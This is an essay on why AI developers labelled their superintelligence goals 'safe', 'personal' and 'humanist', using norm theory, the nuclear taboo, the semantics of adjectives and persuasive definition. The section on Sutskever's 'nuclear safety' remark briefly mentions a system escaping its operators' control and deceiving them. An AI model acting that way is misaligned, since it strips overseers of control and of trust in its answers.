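# "Safe," "personal" and "humanist" superintelligence: do the labels show that developers expect a norm against it?

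## The three names and the question they raise

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Between June 2024 and November 2025, three developers announced that they meant to build it. Safe Superintelligence Inc., a start-up, promised a "safe" superintelligence, Meta a "personal" one, and Microsoft AI a "humanist" one. The companies may have chosen these adjectives because they expected superintelligence to become disreputable and wanted to establish early which kind would stay respectable. Other readings credit them with less foresight, and some with better motives.

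### Superintelligence and AGI

The older name for the industry's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual work. Writers disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI or superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. It defines superintelligence as far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) requires only human-level cognitive abilities for AGI and anything beyond them for superintelligence. News reports use looser definitions still. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* defined superintelligence as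 AI systems "smarter than humans". A system slightly better than most professionals at most desk work would count as superintelligence under the loosest of these definitions but fall far short of the strictest.

AGI and superintelligence are closer as goals than their definitions suggest, because many researchers expect the first to lead to the second. AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which then does the research better still. Rendall and colleagues describe how this loop could run fast enough to cause an "intelligence explosion", though they also report the sceptics' reply that new ideas still have to get through procurement, production and everyday use. If the loop does run fast, AGI would soon be followed by something much stronger, so a company that announces AGI as its goal has in effect announced superintelligence too.

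Before 2024 developers mostly said AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used the term in its 2018 charter. When "superintelligence" came up, it was often as something to be wary of. In 2023 three OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on the governance of superintelligence, which Hatz lists among the proposals for an international oversight body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. A year later Sutskever was running a company with the word in its name. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* describes how the term moved from science fiction into business strategy. The term AGI remained in use, and Axios's *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described Microsoft as trying to catch up in a race to build AGI.

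### The announcements

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month after leaving OpenAI, where he had been chief scientist. According to Fortune (2024), the founders picked the name to reflect the company's purpose. On its website, the company called itself the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would aim directly at superintelligence and sell nothing along the way.

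Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the company's announcement first in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full, and a month later in a published letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. Microsoft's announcement was *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay by Suleyman (2025), the head of its AI division.

| Date | Developer | Adjective | The developer's words |
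|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence Inc. | safe | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta (memo to staff) | personal | "personal superintelligence for everyone" |
| 30 July 2025 | Meta (public letter) | personal | "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" |
| 6 November 2025 | Microsoft AI | humanist | "we're working towards Humanist Superintelligence" |

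The companies moved from AGI to superintelligence, a larger ambition, and added an adjective that softened it. A company that only wanted to reassure people could have kept saying AGI, or just AI, and one that only wanted to sound ambitious could have said "superintelligence" without an adjective. Any explanation of these adjectives, called qualifiers from here on, therefore has to account for why the companies combined a more alarming noun with a reassuring adjective.

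It is only partly right to say that developers "renamed" their goal. Safe Superintelligence was a new company with nothing to rename. Meta regrouped existing teams and added a new lab, and Microsoft formed a new team inside an existing division. Only Safe Superintelligence has its adjective in its name, which counts a little against the view that the adjective was the whole point. The other two units are called Meta Superintelligence Labs and the MAI Superintelligence Team. Zuckerberg also opened his memo with the bare term, telling staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", and introduced "personal" a few lines later.

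### Norm, stigma and taboo

"Disreputable" is a loose word, and it covers at least three conditions that a developer would have reason to fear to different degrees.

The mildest is breaking a norm. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". For example, armies ought not to fire on medics. Unlike a habit, a norm carries a moral judgement, and it can exist even while some actors ignore it. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for norms in what people say as well as in what they do. In the 1990s, the United States government kept explaining why it needed landmines in South Korea, which they argue it would not have had to do if nobody had thought landmines were wrong.

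That argument is a reason to study these adjectives. A developer that calls its superintelligence "safe" without being asked sounds somewhat like a government justifying its landmines. But companies also use reassuring adjectives for products that face no prospect of a ban, such as breakfast cereal.

Stigma is disapproval of an actor for belonging to a category, whatever its individual conduct. Some investors refuse to buy shares in any cigarette maker, even one that obeys every advertising rule. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) uses smoking as its model: once scientists had won the argument about harm, growing stigma led increasingly powerful organisations to oppose smoking. Good behaviour can satisfy a norm but does little against a stigma, so a company facing one has to get itself out of the category, and a qualifier such as "safe" might help it do that.

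A taboo is stronger still. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) calls it a particularly forceful prohibition that protects people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. It typically covers things people do not do, say or touch. One of her examples is the Hindu taboo on eating beef. A taboo of this sort has a bright line, so eating even a small amount violates it. If superintelligence ever became taboo in that sense, a "personal" or "humanist" version would presumably be prohibited too.

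### How a norm hardens

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong or that a neglected one is required. Much of their work is naming things, because new words make people see an issue where they had seen none. The norm about medics goes back to one such campaigner, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who came upon the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross.

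If the campaigners win over enough important actors, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Governments then adopt the norm partly because others have. They want to conform, look legitimate and think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, as happened with women's right to vote.

The stages can differ greatly in length. The Seneca Falls convention of 1848 was an early landmark of the campaign for women's suffrage, but by 1930 only twenty states had given women the vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The landmine campaign moved much faster. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 behind the treaty that December. Many norms never reach a tipping point, but in both these cases it came at around a third of the world's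 states. Finnemore and Sikkink offer this regularity tentatively, without a theory to explain it. It also matters which states join, since a ban on mines means little without the countries that make them.

In these terms, a norm hardens when it passes from emergence into cascade, and above all when governments write it into treaties and rules, because that settles what counts as a violation. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which applies the same three stages to AI-written propaganda, divides a norm into a prescription (what to do or not do) and parameters (the situations in which it applies). People argue over both during emergence. The best time to seek an exemption is therefore "before the norm hardens," that is, while it is still undecided whether a prohibition would cover all superintelligence or only some kinds, such as those that nobody can control.

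A norm against superintelligence, if one is coming, looks to be in its first stage, emergence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that in late 2025 about 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The United States, which would surely count as a critical state here, has meanwhile moved in the opposite direction. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race.

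Finnemore and Sikkink based their model on the behaviour of states, so it needs some adapting to fit this case. Their threshold of one third of the world's governments has no obvious counterpart among a handful of AI companies. But they also mention campaigners who bypassed governments and pressed a company directly, as in the fight over McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes, so the theory does take some account of firms.

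### The comparison with the nuclear taboo

Scholars asking what such a norm might look like often turn to nuclear weapons, because few other technologies offer a precedent for harm on the scale they have in mind. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, most of them concerned with deterrence, treaties, inspection and safety rules. Tannenwald's account of the nuclear taboo instead describes how a powerful technology lost its respectability. In the 1950s American leaders expected the bomb to become "just another weapon", but revulsion spread from the largest bombs to all of them, including the small battlefield weapons that some officials had considered usable. A popular movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb did much to build the taboo, against steady resistance from the US government. Campaigners later extended the stigma to the people who defended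 the weapons, as E-IR recounts.

The nuclear taboo is an imperfect comparison. It forbids using the weapons first, and five recognised nuclear states still lawfully possess them, whereas opponents of superintelligence want nobody to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contrasts the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains an existing threat, with the new agreement, which would keep a threat from coming into existence. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and several of the scholars in Hatz's review see nothing yet like the consensus about danger that followed 1945.

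### The hypothesis and its rivals

The rest of the discussion examines the hypothesis that developers chose these qualifiers because they expected a norm against superintelligence to form. Under this "pre-emption hypothesis", they wanted to define the permitted version, meaning the kind of superintelligence development that would stay acceptable, before the norm was firmly established.

This claim is hard to establish because it concerns what people foresaw and intended. For it to be true, someone must have chosen "safe" or "humanist" expecting that the word might one day serve as an exemption. The word could later serve that purpose even if nobody chose it for that reason, and there are more ordinary reasons to choose it.

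One explanation for the labels is market positioning. Meta and Microsoft were both behind their competitors when they took up superintelligence. Fortune's account of the Meta memo emphasizes the disappointing performance of Llama 4, Meta's latest model family, and the company's lack of a "reasoning" model to match its competitors'. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft had only just got out of a deal with OpenAI that limited what Suleyman could do. A latecomer needs to tell customers and investors why its product will be different, and an adjective is a quick way to do it. Zuckerberg's letter contrasts Meta with "others in the industry" who would use superintelligence to automate all valuable work. That could be an early plea to future regulators, but it reads at least as naturally as a dig at competitors.

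Recruitment may explain even more, because it accounts for both the bold noun and the soft adjective. Safe Superintelligence ended its founding statement with "Join us", and Suleyman ended his essay by inviting job applications. Zuckerberg's memo is largely a list of eleven researchers hired from rival labs, at a time when, according to Altman, Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org*, described the reorganisation as a bet on capital, talent and computing power. People who can work anywhere may want a historic project, which "superintelligence" offers, and some will also want one they can defend to their friends, which the adjective may help them do.

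The founders and executives may also have simply meant what they said. Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Someone who believes that would naturally specify which kind of superintelligence he intends to build, whether or not he expected anyone to forbid the other kinds. Sincere belief is the hardest rival explanation to separate from pre-emption, since a person can expect a norm because he thinks it is needed, and hope to be bound by it. In his essay, Suleyman wrote that the time had come to consider what "societal boundaries, norms and laws" people want around superintelligence.

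## What an adjective does to the word "superintelligence"

Grammar partly determines how much a company commits itself to when it says "safe superintelligence." An adjective can modify a noun in several ways, and English often doesn't show which one the speaker means. Two people can therefore accept the same sentence but understand the company's promise differently.

### Three ways to hear "safe superintelligence"

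A restrictive adjective picks out some members of a class, as when someone asks for the red pen. A descriptive adjective, which linguists usually call non-restrictive, applies to everything the noun covers. *The Semantic Classification of Adjectives. A View from Syntax* illustrates the difference with the sentence "Every blessed person was healed", which can mean that everyone was healed or that only the blessed people were. In Italian, word order sometimes shows which is meant. For example, *noiose* ("boring") can only be descriptive when it comes before its noun. In English, both kinds of adjective normally come before the noun.

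*Fake Guns and Stone Lions* (Coulson and Fauconnier, 1999) reports that the philosopher Hans Kamp defines an adjective A as privative if, for a noun N, the claim "No AN is an N" is necessarily true. "Fake" seems to qualify, because no fake gun is a gun.

People can read "safe superintelligence" in all three ways. Read restrictively, it means that superintelligence can be safe or unsafe and that the company intends to build the safe kind. Read descriptively, it is a promise that whatever superintelligence the company builds will be safe. To someone who thinks that nobody could control a system so far beyond human ability, the phrase is a contradiction. For that person, "safe" works rather like "fake", because a system that people could control would not be superintelligent.

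The parallel with fake guns isn't exact, because fake guns exist and shops sell them. If the pessimist is right, a company selling "safe superintelligence" must be wrong about one of the two words, so its customers have bought either something weaker than superintelligence or something dangerous.

Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, uses "safe" in both the restrictive and the descriptive sense. It calls building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time, which makes sense only if superintelligence could also turn out unsafe. A few lines later, it calls safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap", which applies the adjective to anything the company makes. This need not be deceptive, since a company keeps its name whether or not the name describes its products accurately.

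### What the phrase takes for granted

Everyone understands the question "Is that gun real or fake?", though it should make no sense if a fake gun is not a gun. In *Compositionality and coercion in semantics* (2007), the linguist Barbara Partee argues that listeners briefly stretch the word "gun" to cover imitations. They do this because people try to interpret any description so that some things fit it and some things don't, a habit she and Kamp named the Non-Vacuity Principle.

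Partee then argues that no adjective is truly privative. Part of her evidence is that Polish speakers can separate "counterfeit" and "imaginary" from their nouns, as they can "large" and "skilful", but not "alleged". Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, disagrees, defending the simpler view that a fake gun is not a gun but is meant to resemble one. The habit of looking for something that fits is plausible whichever of them is right about "fake".

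The habit leads people who hear "safe superintelligence" to assume that a safe kind could exist. A speaker who uses the phrase presupposes this instead of arguing for it. A critic who replies "yours won't be safe" has already accepted the assumption. To reject it, the critic has to say that safe superintelligence is impossible, which is harder to argue and sounds more extreme. The presupposition is only a default, since people talk about perpetual-motion machines without believing in them. But people have failed to build those for centuries, and nobody has yet tried to build a superintelligence and failed.

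The descriptive reading assumes more. Truswell notes in *Non-restrictive Adjective Interpretation and Association with Focus* that grammarians have long linked descriptive adjectives to presupposition. Someone who hears "safe" descriptively is asked to assume that this company's system will be safe, not just that some company's could be.

Partee's account also points to a less obvious risk, that listeners may loosen the meaning of the noun. A listener who doubts that anything vastly cleverer than people could be safe can still make sense of the phrase by accepting a weaker system as a "superintelligence", much as listeners loosen "gun". This is easy to do because published definitions differ so widely. A developer's system could then count as a "safe superintelligence" without any progress on safety.

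The adjective's meaning can shift too. Partee points out that a two-year-old's "really tall snowman" may be much shorter than one built by linguistics students. What counts as tall depends on the comparison class, the set of things the speaker is comparing it with. "Safe" can work the same way, since a motorcycle that is safe for a motorcycle is more dangerous than most toasters. But Morzycki (2013), in *Modification*, also describes adjectives that apply only at the top of their scale, such as "dry", which describes only things that are completely dry. "Completely safe" sounds as natural as "completely dry", so the public may hear "safe" as a promise of no danger when an engineer meant an acceptable risk for a machine of that type.

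### The contrast class

A restrictive adjective before "superintelligence" implies a contrast with an unnamed bad kind that other people are presumably building. "Safe" suggests that competitors are reckless, "personal" suggests that the other kind belongs to an institution, and "humanist" suggests that it has no particular regard for people. Listeners infer the contrast themselves, so the speaker doesn't have to accuse anybody.

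Politicians use the same device. Ronald Reagan spoke of the "truly needy", a term that *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) describes as a means of cutting social benefits. The adverb "truly" suggested that some people on benefits were not really needy and could do without the money, and nobody had to say who they were.

If one kind of superintelligence is to be permitted, other kinds must be forbidden, and the adjective's contrast class is the obvious candidate. This is why the pre-emption hypothesis depends so heavily on single words. But a contrast class need not consist of rivals' products. "This is a sharp knife" is a sensible remark even though, as Partee observes, knives in general are sharp. A company might likewise say "safe" with only its own possible failures in mind.

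The adjective can also work against the company that uses it. A company that says "safe superintelligence" restrictively concedes that superintelligence may be unsafe, and campaigners for a ban can quote that concession. If people later stop believing the adjective, the company is left promoting superintelligence after implying that it may be unsafe.

### Persuasive definition

A company that chooses an attractive adjective can also try to decide what it means. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson named this manoeuvre in "Persuasive Definitions", a 1938 article in *Mind*, and Oya (2021), in *Presentación. Las definiciones persuasivas según Charles L. Stevenson*, credits him with being the first to point it out clearly. Stevenson thought many words have both a descriptive meaning, which fixes what they apply to, and an emotive meaning, the feeling they tend to arouse. A persuasive definition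 changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the feeling, with the conscious or unconscious purpose of redirecting people's approval.

His main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities, so the word became a compliment. They then applied it loosely to people who had only some of the qualities, and its meaning blurred. Then someone who cared little for reading itself announced that the "real" meaning of culture was imaginative sensitivity, though no one had used the word in quite that way before. The definition succeeded because the word was by then firmly a compliment and its meaning was vague enough for the change to go unnoticed. As a result, the community thought more highly of imaginative people and less highly of well-read ones.

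Stevenson found the same thing in real disputes. When nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", Stevenson thought it foolish to reply that this was merely a matter of definition, because the critics were withholding an honour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes him as saying that "words are prizes", which people compete to award to the qualities they favour. "True" and "real" often signal this move, as when someone says that true courage is strength against hostile public opinion, or that true love is a communion of minds. He also quotes a character in an Aldous Huxley novel who mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", by which they mean a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

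A writer can also do the reverse, keeping a word's descriptive meaning while changing the feeling attached to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who set out to move lust from the category of sin to that of virtue. He means by "lust" roughly what everyone else means, but wants his readers to think better of it.

AI developers can attempt both. "Safe" already expresses approval, so a company that calls its system safe because its safety research is keeping pace with its other research has given the word a new and narrower meaning. "Superintelligence", however, excites many engineers and investors and frightens many other people. Repeatedly putting it next to "personal" or "humanist" may make it sound friendlier without changing what it refers to, which is closer to what Blackburn did for lust.

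Stevenson's reading of Plato's *Republic* suggests when each would be worth attempting. Socrates argues that justice is good before he says what it is. Stevenson thinks he had to, because opponents such as Thrasymachus were turning "justice" into a term of contempt, and calling one's ideal "true justice" doesn't help if the word has become an insult. By the same logic, a developer benefits from describing its product as the true or proper kind of superintelligence only while the word keeps some of its appeal. If the word became a stigma, the developer would do better to narrow the definition to exclude its own product. Pruś and Aberdein mention a precedent in American land policy, where President George H. W. Bush introduced a definition of "wetland" that left out some wetlands so that investors could develop them.

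### Objections to the idea

Some objections are aimed at Stevenson's emotivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes more than they describe facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers several objections to that view serious, but persuasive definition doesn't depend on it. Oya points out that persuasive definition requires only that a word can keep its evaluative charge when its factual meaning changes.

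A more damaging worry is that all definitions may be persuasive, since everyone who proposes one wants other people to adopt it, and the term would then be uninformative. Pruś and Aberdein reply that a definition is persuasive when somebody offers it to support a claim under discussion and an alternative definition is available. By this test, a dictionary entry for a full English breakfast is not normally persuasive. The category is still wide, though, and would include most of what AI companies have said about their labels.

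Philosophers also disagree about whether persuasive definition is dishonest. Richard Robinson called it "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", because it leads people to change their values while believing they are only correcting their knowledge of the facts. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton thought this too harsh. He proposed treating such a definition as an argument, with the burden of proof on the person who offers it and the audience free to defend the old meaning. Stevenson himself had said that identifying persuasion is not the same as condemning it.

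Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, raises the most relevant objection here: a charge of persuasive definition is much easier to make than to rebut. Almost any company that explains what it means by "safe" could face one. The philosopher Keith Burgess-Jackson had suggested that a redefinition is legitimate if it settles borderline cases and has a theory behind it. Aberdein answers that a new theory can create the borderline cases it then settles, so the definer benefits from confusion the theory caused. He would ask instead whether the speaker makes the underlying theory clear and justifies the new use. He finds Gandhi's definition of victory, as one in which the defeated do not hate the victor, acceptable because the remark itself suggests how someone might argue for it. He also has little objection to "pro-life" and "pro-choice", which he regards as efficient public relations that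 are unlikely to mislead anyone.

That seems the right standard for the AI labels too. Pruś and Aberdein add that persuasive definitions are acceptable only in some kinds of conversation, so a label can meet the standard in one setting and fail it in another. Readers of a recruitment notice expect a company to describe itself attractively. If a legislator copied the company's label into an exemption from a ban, what was legal would start to depend on the company's private meaning.

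### Behaviour, control and purpose

The three qualifiers don't compete to describe the same property.

| Qualifier | What it describes | Worry it answers | A system that fits it but fails another |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | how the system behaves | it may cause harm that nobody intended | a reliable system that serves only one dictator |
| personal | who holds and directs it | a few institutions may hold all the power | a system that helps each owner do anything, including make a pathogen |
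| humanist | its purpose and limits | it may stop serving people or escape their direction | a medical research system, under close supervision, that one company owns |

The dictator's system counts as safe only if "safe" covers accidents but not misuse. The word could cover every kind of bad outcome, including the other two worries, but that standard would be very hard to meet and even harder to check. The narrower meaning is more useful, though it leaves open many questions about power and purpose.

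### Four tests of content

A shopper can learn something from the word "organic" on a carton of milk and very little from "wholesome". Four questions bring out the difference, and they apply equally well to superintelligence:

1. Does the label exclude anything its owner could profitably build?
2. Can anyone measure whether a given system is excluded?
3. Who judges?
4. What does compliance cost the owner?

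An organic farmer gives up pesticides that would have paid for themselves, lets outside inspectors check, and usually accepts a smaller harvest. A dairy can print "wholesome" on its labels without giving up anything, so even the worst dairy can use the word.

A company with no consumer products loses little by promising not to make any, while the same promise might ruin a competitor. A label that implies such a promise has real content, but it is weak evidence that the company sacrificed anything.

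The answers to these questions don't reveal a founder's motive. A sincere founder may choose a vague word because nobody yet knows how to measure what she cares about. A cynical founder may also choose a vague word, because it will fit whatever rule is eventually adopted, or a precise word, because regulators like precision.

### One system under three labels

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose AI agent that outperforms experts in every field, works unsupervised for weeks and has a billion paying customers. Almost anyone would call it a superintelligence. Whether it is also safe, personal or humanist depends on how strictly one reads each word.

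The description doesn't make the agent unsafe by definition. Safe Superintelligence says it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". As written, this rules out selling the agent before the safety work has caught up, which would be very profitable. But the company gives no units for measuring whether safety is ahead of capabilities.

Measuring harm directly is difficult at this scale. Suppose the agent does something seriously harmful once in every million weeks of use. With a billion customers running it continuously, that comes to about a thousand incidents a week. A trial of 10,000 weeks of use would show no incidents about 99 times in 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no worse than one in a million, testers would need around three million weeks of use without an incident, and even then the agent might behave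 differently outside the trial. Finding qualified evaluators is also difficult, because an agent that outperforms experts in every field also outperforms the experts who evaluate it. Testing would also delay release, which would hurt the company more with every month that a competitor was already selling.

"Personal" can mean that something belongs to its user, like a personal computer, or that it serves a customer on a company's behalf, like a personal banker. The label looks like an easier fit because a billion people have the agent, but if customers choose the tasks and the company can alter the agent, withdraw it or steer its advice towards advertisers, it is personal in the banker's sense. An auditor could check who is able to overrule whom, so this part of the label is fairly measurable. How much the company sacrifices also depends on which sense it means. Selling to everyone is good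 business and hardly a sacrifice, whereas giving up control over a billion customers' agents would be a large one.

Zuckerberg's letter contrasted Meta's plan for personal superintelligence with using superintelligence to automate all valuable work. But a billion customers would include many employers, and an agent that beats experts in every field could do their employees' jobs no matter who owned it. The agent could therefore count as personal because of who holds it and still lead to the automation that the label was meant to exclude.

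How much "humanist" rules out depends on whether it refers mainly to purpose or mainly to limits. If a humanist system is one that exists to serve people, the company can cite satisfied customers as evidence, and it is hard to think of a profitable product that the label would exclude. If the word requires firm limits on what the agent may do without human direction, then running unsupervised for weeks probably disqualifies a system, and working in every field may too. Outsiders could check these limits by counting the hours between human approvals or listing the actions that need permission. The limits would also cost the company sales, because the ability to leave the agent alone for weeks is a large part of what customers would be paying for.

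## "Safe": Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence has no business other than building superintelligence, so the word "safe" has to describe the whole company. The founders explained what they were promising in a statement of just over 200 words, and Sutskever has added to it in a few interviews since.

### The founding statement

The founders promised "one goal and one product" because they hoped to avoid what Sutskever called a "competitive rat race", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. A company with a chatbot has to answer complaints, match competitors' releases and spend researchers' time on features. The founders wanted to avoid these demands, and wrote that their business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

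That insulates the company from customers, but it also leaves the company without income and so more dependent on investors, who will eventually want a return. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, pointed out that the founders had not explained how they would pay their bills or reward their backers, or whether they would cap investors' profits as OpenAI did.

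The founders also wrote that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems for engineers and scientists to solve. "In tandem" suggests that the same research should deliver both, whereas at many AI companies one group makes a model more capable while another tests it and adds restraints. The founders also assume that safety has a technical solution.

The most demanding promise is that safety "always remains ahead" of capabilities. The founders gave no units for measuring this, but it could mean that the company won't train a system until it knows how to control one that powerful. Capabilities could then advance only as fast as safety research allowed, and the company would have to stop whenever that research stalled. The founders named no circumstances in which they would stop, and they didn't define "safe", specify a test that a system would have to pass or name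 an outsider to judge the result.

### "Safe like nuclear safety"

At the launch, Sutskever partly defined "safe" by telling Bloomberg that he meant "safe like nuclear safety" as opposed to "trust and safety", the name internet companies give to their content moderation teams. A failure in the nuclear sense would be a system escaping its operators' control and causing a catastrophe, whereas a chatbot insulting someone would be a failure of trust and safety.

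GZERO Media objected that Sutskever's meaning of "safe" was too narrow, and asked whether a system is still safe if it perpetuates racial bias, makes things up or deceives its users. Bias and invented facts do seem to fall mostly outside his meaning, but deception doesn't, because operators who can't trust a very capable system's answers may not be able to tell whether they still control it.

The nuclear comparison also sets a higher standard than Sutskever may have intended. Regulators license nuclear power stations, inspectors visit them, and engineers estimate the odds of failures before anyone switches on the reactor. This is possible because engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail. Nobody understands superintelligence that well, and Safe Superintelligence has not announced any licensing or inspection of its own work.

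In September 2024, Reuters asked Sutskever how the company would decide what counts as safe (*Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup*, 2024). He replied that answering this would take significant research and that he had no definitive answers yet. He was also unsure whether he would release a human-level system before superintelligence.

One of his remarks to Reuters seems to conflict with the promise that safety will always remain ahead. He compared his research to climbing a mountain and said the most important safety work would take place once the company reached the top, when everything people know about AI would change again. If the top is superintelligence itself, that work would come too late. He more probably meant a new method of building AI, which would leave some time between its discovery and superintelligence. Even then, the company would have to find the method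 before learning how to make it safe. Whether safety stayed ahead would depend on how long the company waited before scaling the method up.

### What "safe" implied about OpenAI

Sutskever had already worked on this problem at OpenAI. In July 2023, he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a project on "superalignment", making a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend. Fortune (2023) quoted their warning that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity". That November, Sutskever joined three independent directors in removing Altman as chief executive. Within days he said he regretted it and called for Altman's return.

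Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. ABC News reported that Leike resigned days later and complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Hetzner adds that Leike accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to give the safety team 20 per cent of its computing power. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI then disbanded the superalignment team.

Safe Superintelligence opened a month later, promising that "product cycles" would not distract it. So soon after Leike's complaint, this sounded like a comment on OpenAI. At about the same time, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had trained Sutskever, told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources spent on it, and that people interested in profits, like Altman, had not.

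Sutskever avoided drawing that contrast himself. When he left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". That may have been politeness or caution, since Hetzner reports that OpenAI had imposed agreements under which former employees could lose their vested shares for criticising it. But in September he still told Reuters that he had a very high opinion of the industry, and that his company claimed only that it could contribute.

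This history explains the label more simply than the pre-emption hypothesis does. Sutskever had spent his last year at OpenAI trying to make superintelligence safe, his team there had disbanded, and he started a company to continue the work. He could have chosen the name without thinking about a future ban.

### From a straight shot to "maybe"

In the November 2025 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," Sutskever answered. He still liked the idea of staying out of the market, because competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said superintelligence might take a long time to arrive, and he had come to think that people can't prepare for powerful AI until they have seen it. He said that even if the company went straight to superintelligence, it would release the system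 gradually, and that his change of mind might affect the company's plans.

Patel gave another reason to release systems early. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them. This argument is good when applied to ordinary faults but weaker for safety in the nuclear sense, because people may not get the chance to correct a catastrophic failure. Gradual release helps with such failures only if the early, weaker versions fail in small ways that resemble how later versions would fail.

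Sutskever also described the product differently from most definitions of superintelligence. He imagined something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, which would know little at first but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and would keep learning after its release. Such a system would be hard to certify as safe, because a test before release would not cover what it learned later. Evaluators would need either to keep testing it or to show that it would stay safe whatever it learned.

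Sutskever favoured building a system that cares about "sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel replied that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so the criterion might do little to keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how to impose it. He warned that people might dislike what a very powerful system did, even if it was single-mindedly pursuing a sensible goal.

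Later in the conversation, Sutskever said that the first real superintelligence should care for sentient life, care for people, be "democratic", or combine some of these. The choice matters because these aims can conflict. For example, a system that gave equal weight to all sentient life might try to close farms that most voters want open. Seventeen months after the launch, he still had several candidates for what a safe superintelligence would value.

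In the interview, Sutskever comes closer to a technical theory of safety when he discusses generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He thinks today's models generalize much worse than people do. He suggested that alignment may be difficult for the same reason, since a system's grasp of human values and its pursuit of them are both fragile. If he is right, one discovery could make AI both more capable and safer, which would explain why the founders wrote "in tandem". But safety can hardly stay ahead of capabilities if both come from the same discovery. A system might also generalize very well, understand human values better than any person and still not act on them.

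The founding statement begins "Superintelligence is within reach", but he told Patel that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of system he had in mind, and guessed that it would take 5 to 20 years.

Sutskever did expect outsiders to intervene. In 2024 he told Reuters that the release of a human-level system "may not just be up to what we decide". He told Patel that governments and the public would want to do something about AI as it became visibly powerful, and he mentioned regulation that might stop companies from deploying it. These remarks show some of the foresight that the pre-emption hypothesis requires, but he made them all after naming the company. He also doesn't seem to have been seeking an exemption. He expected all the leading companies to converge on the same approach to alignment, and the limit on power that he wanted would presumably apply to his own system too.

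### Gross, Nvidia and the missing model

Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, while the company was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. Sutskever told Patel that he refused but that Gross, then chief executive, "in some sense said yes". Gross officially left on 29 June 2025, a day before Zuckerberg's memo on personal superintelligence, and joined Meta's new lab. According to CTech's *I expect miracles*, he parted on good terms and praised the team. One of the three people who had promised "safe" superintelligence had therefore moved to a company promising "personal" superintelligence. Sutskever said nobody else had gone to Meta, so Gross's move is weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

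In a message in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced he was becoming chief executive and told staff and investors that "we know what to do". He presumably meant the research plan, since four months later he told Patel that nobody knew how to build the system itself.

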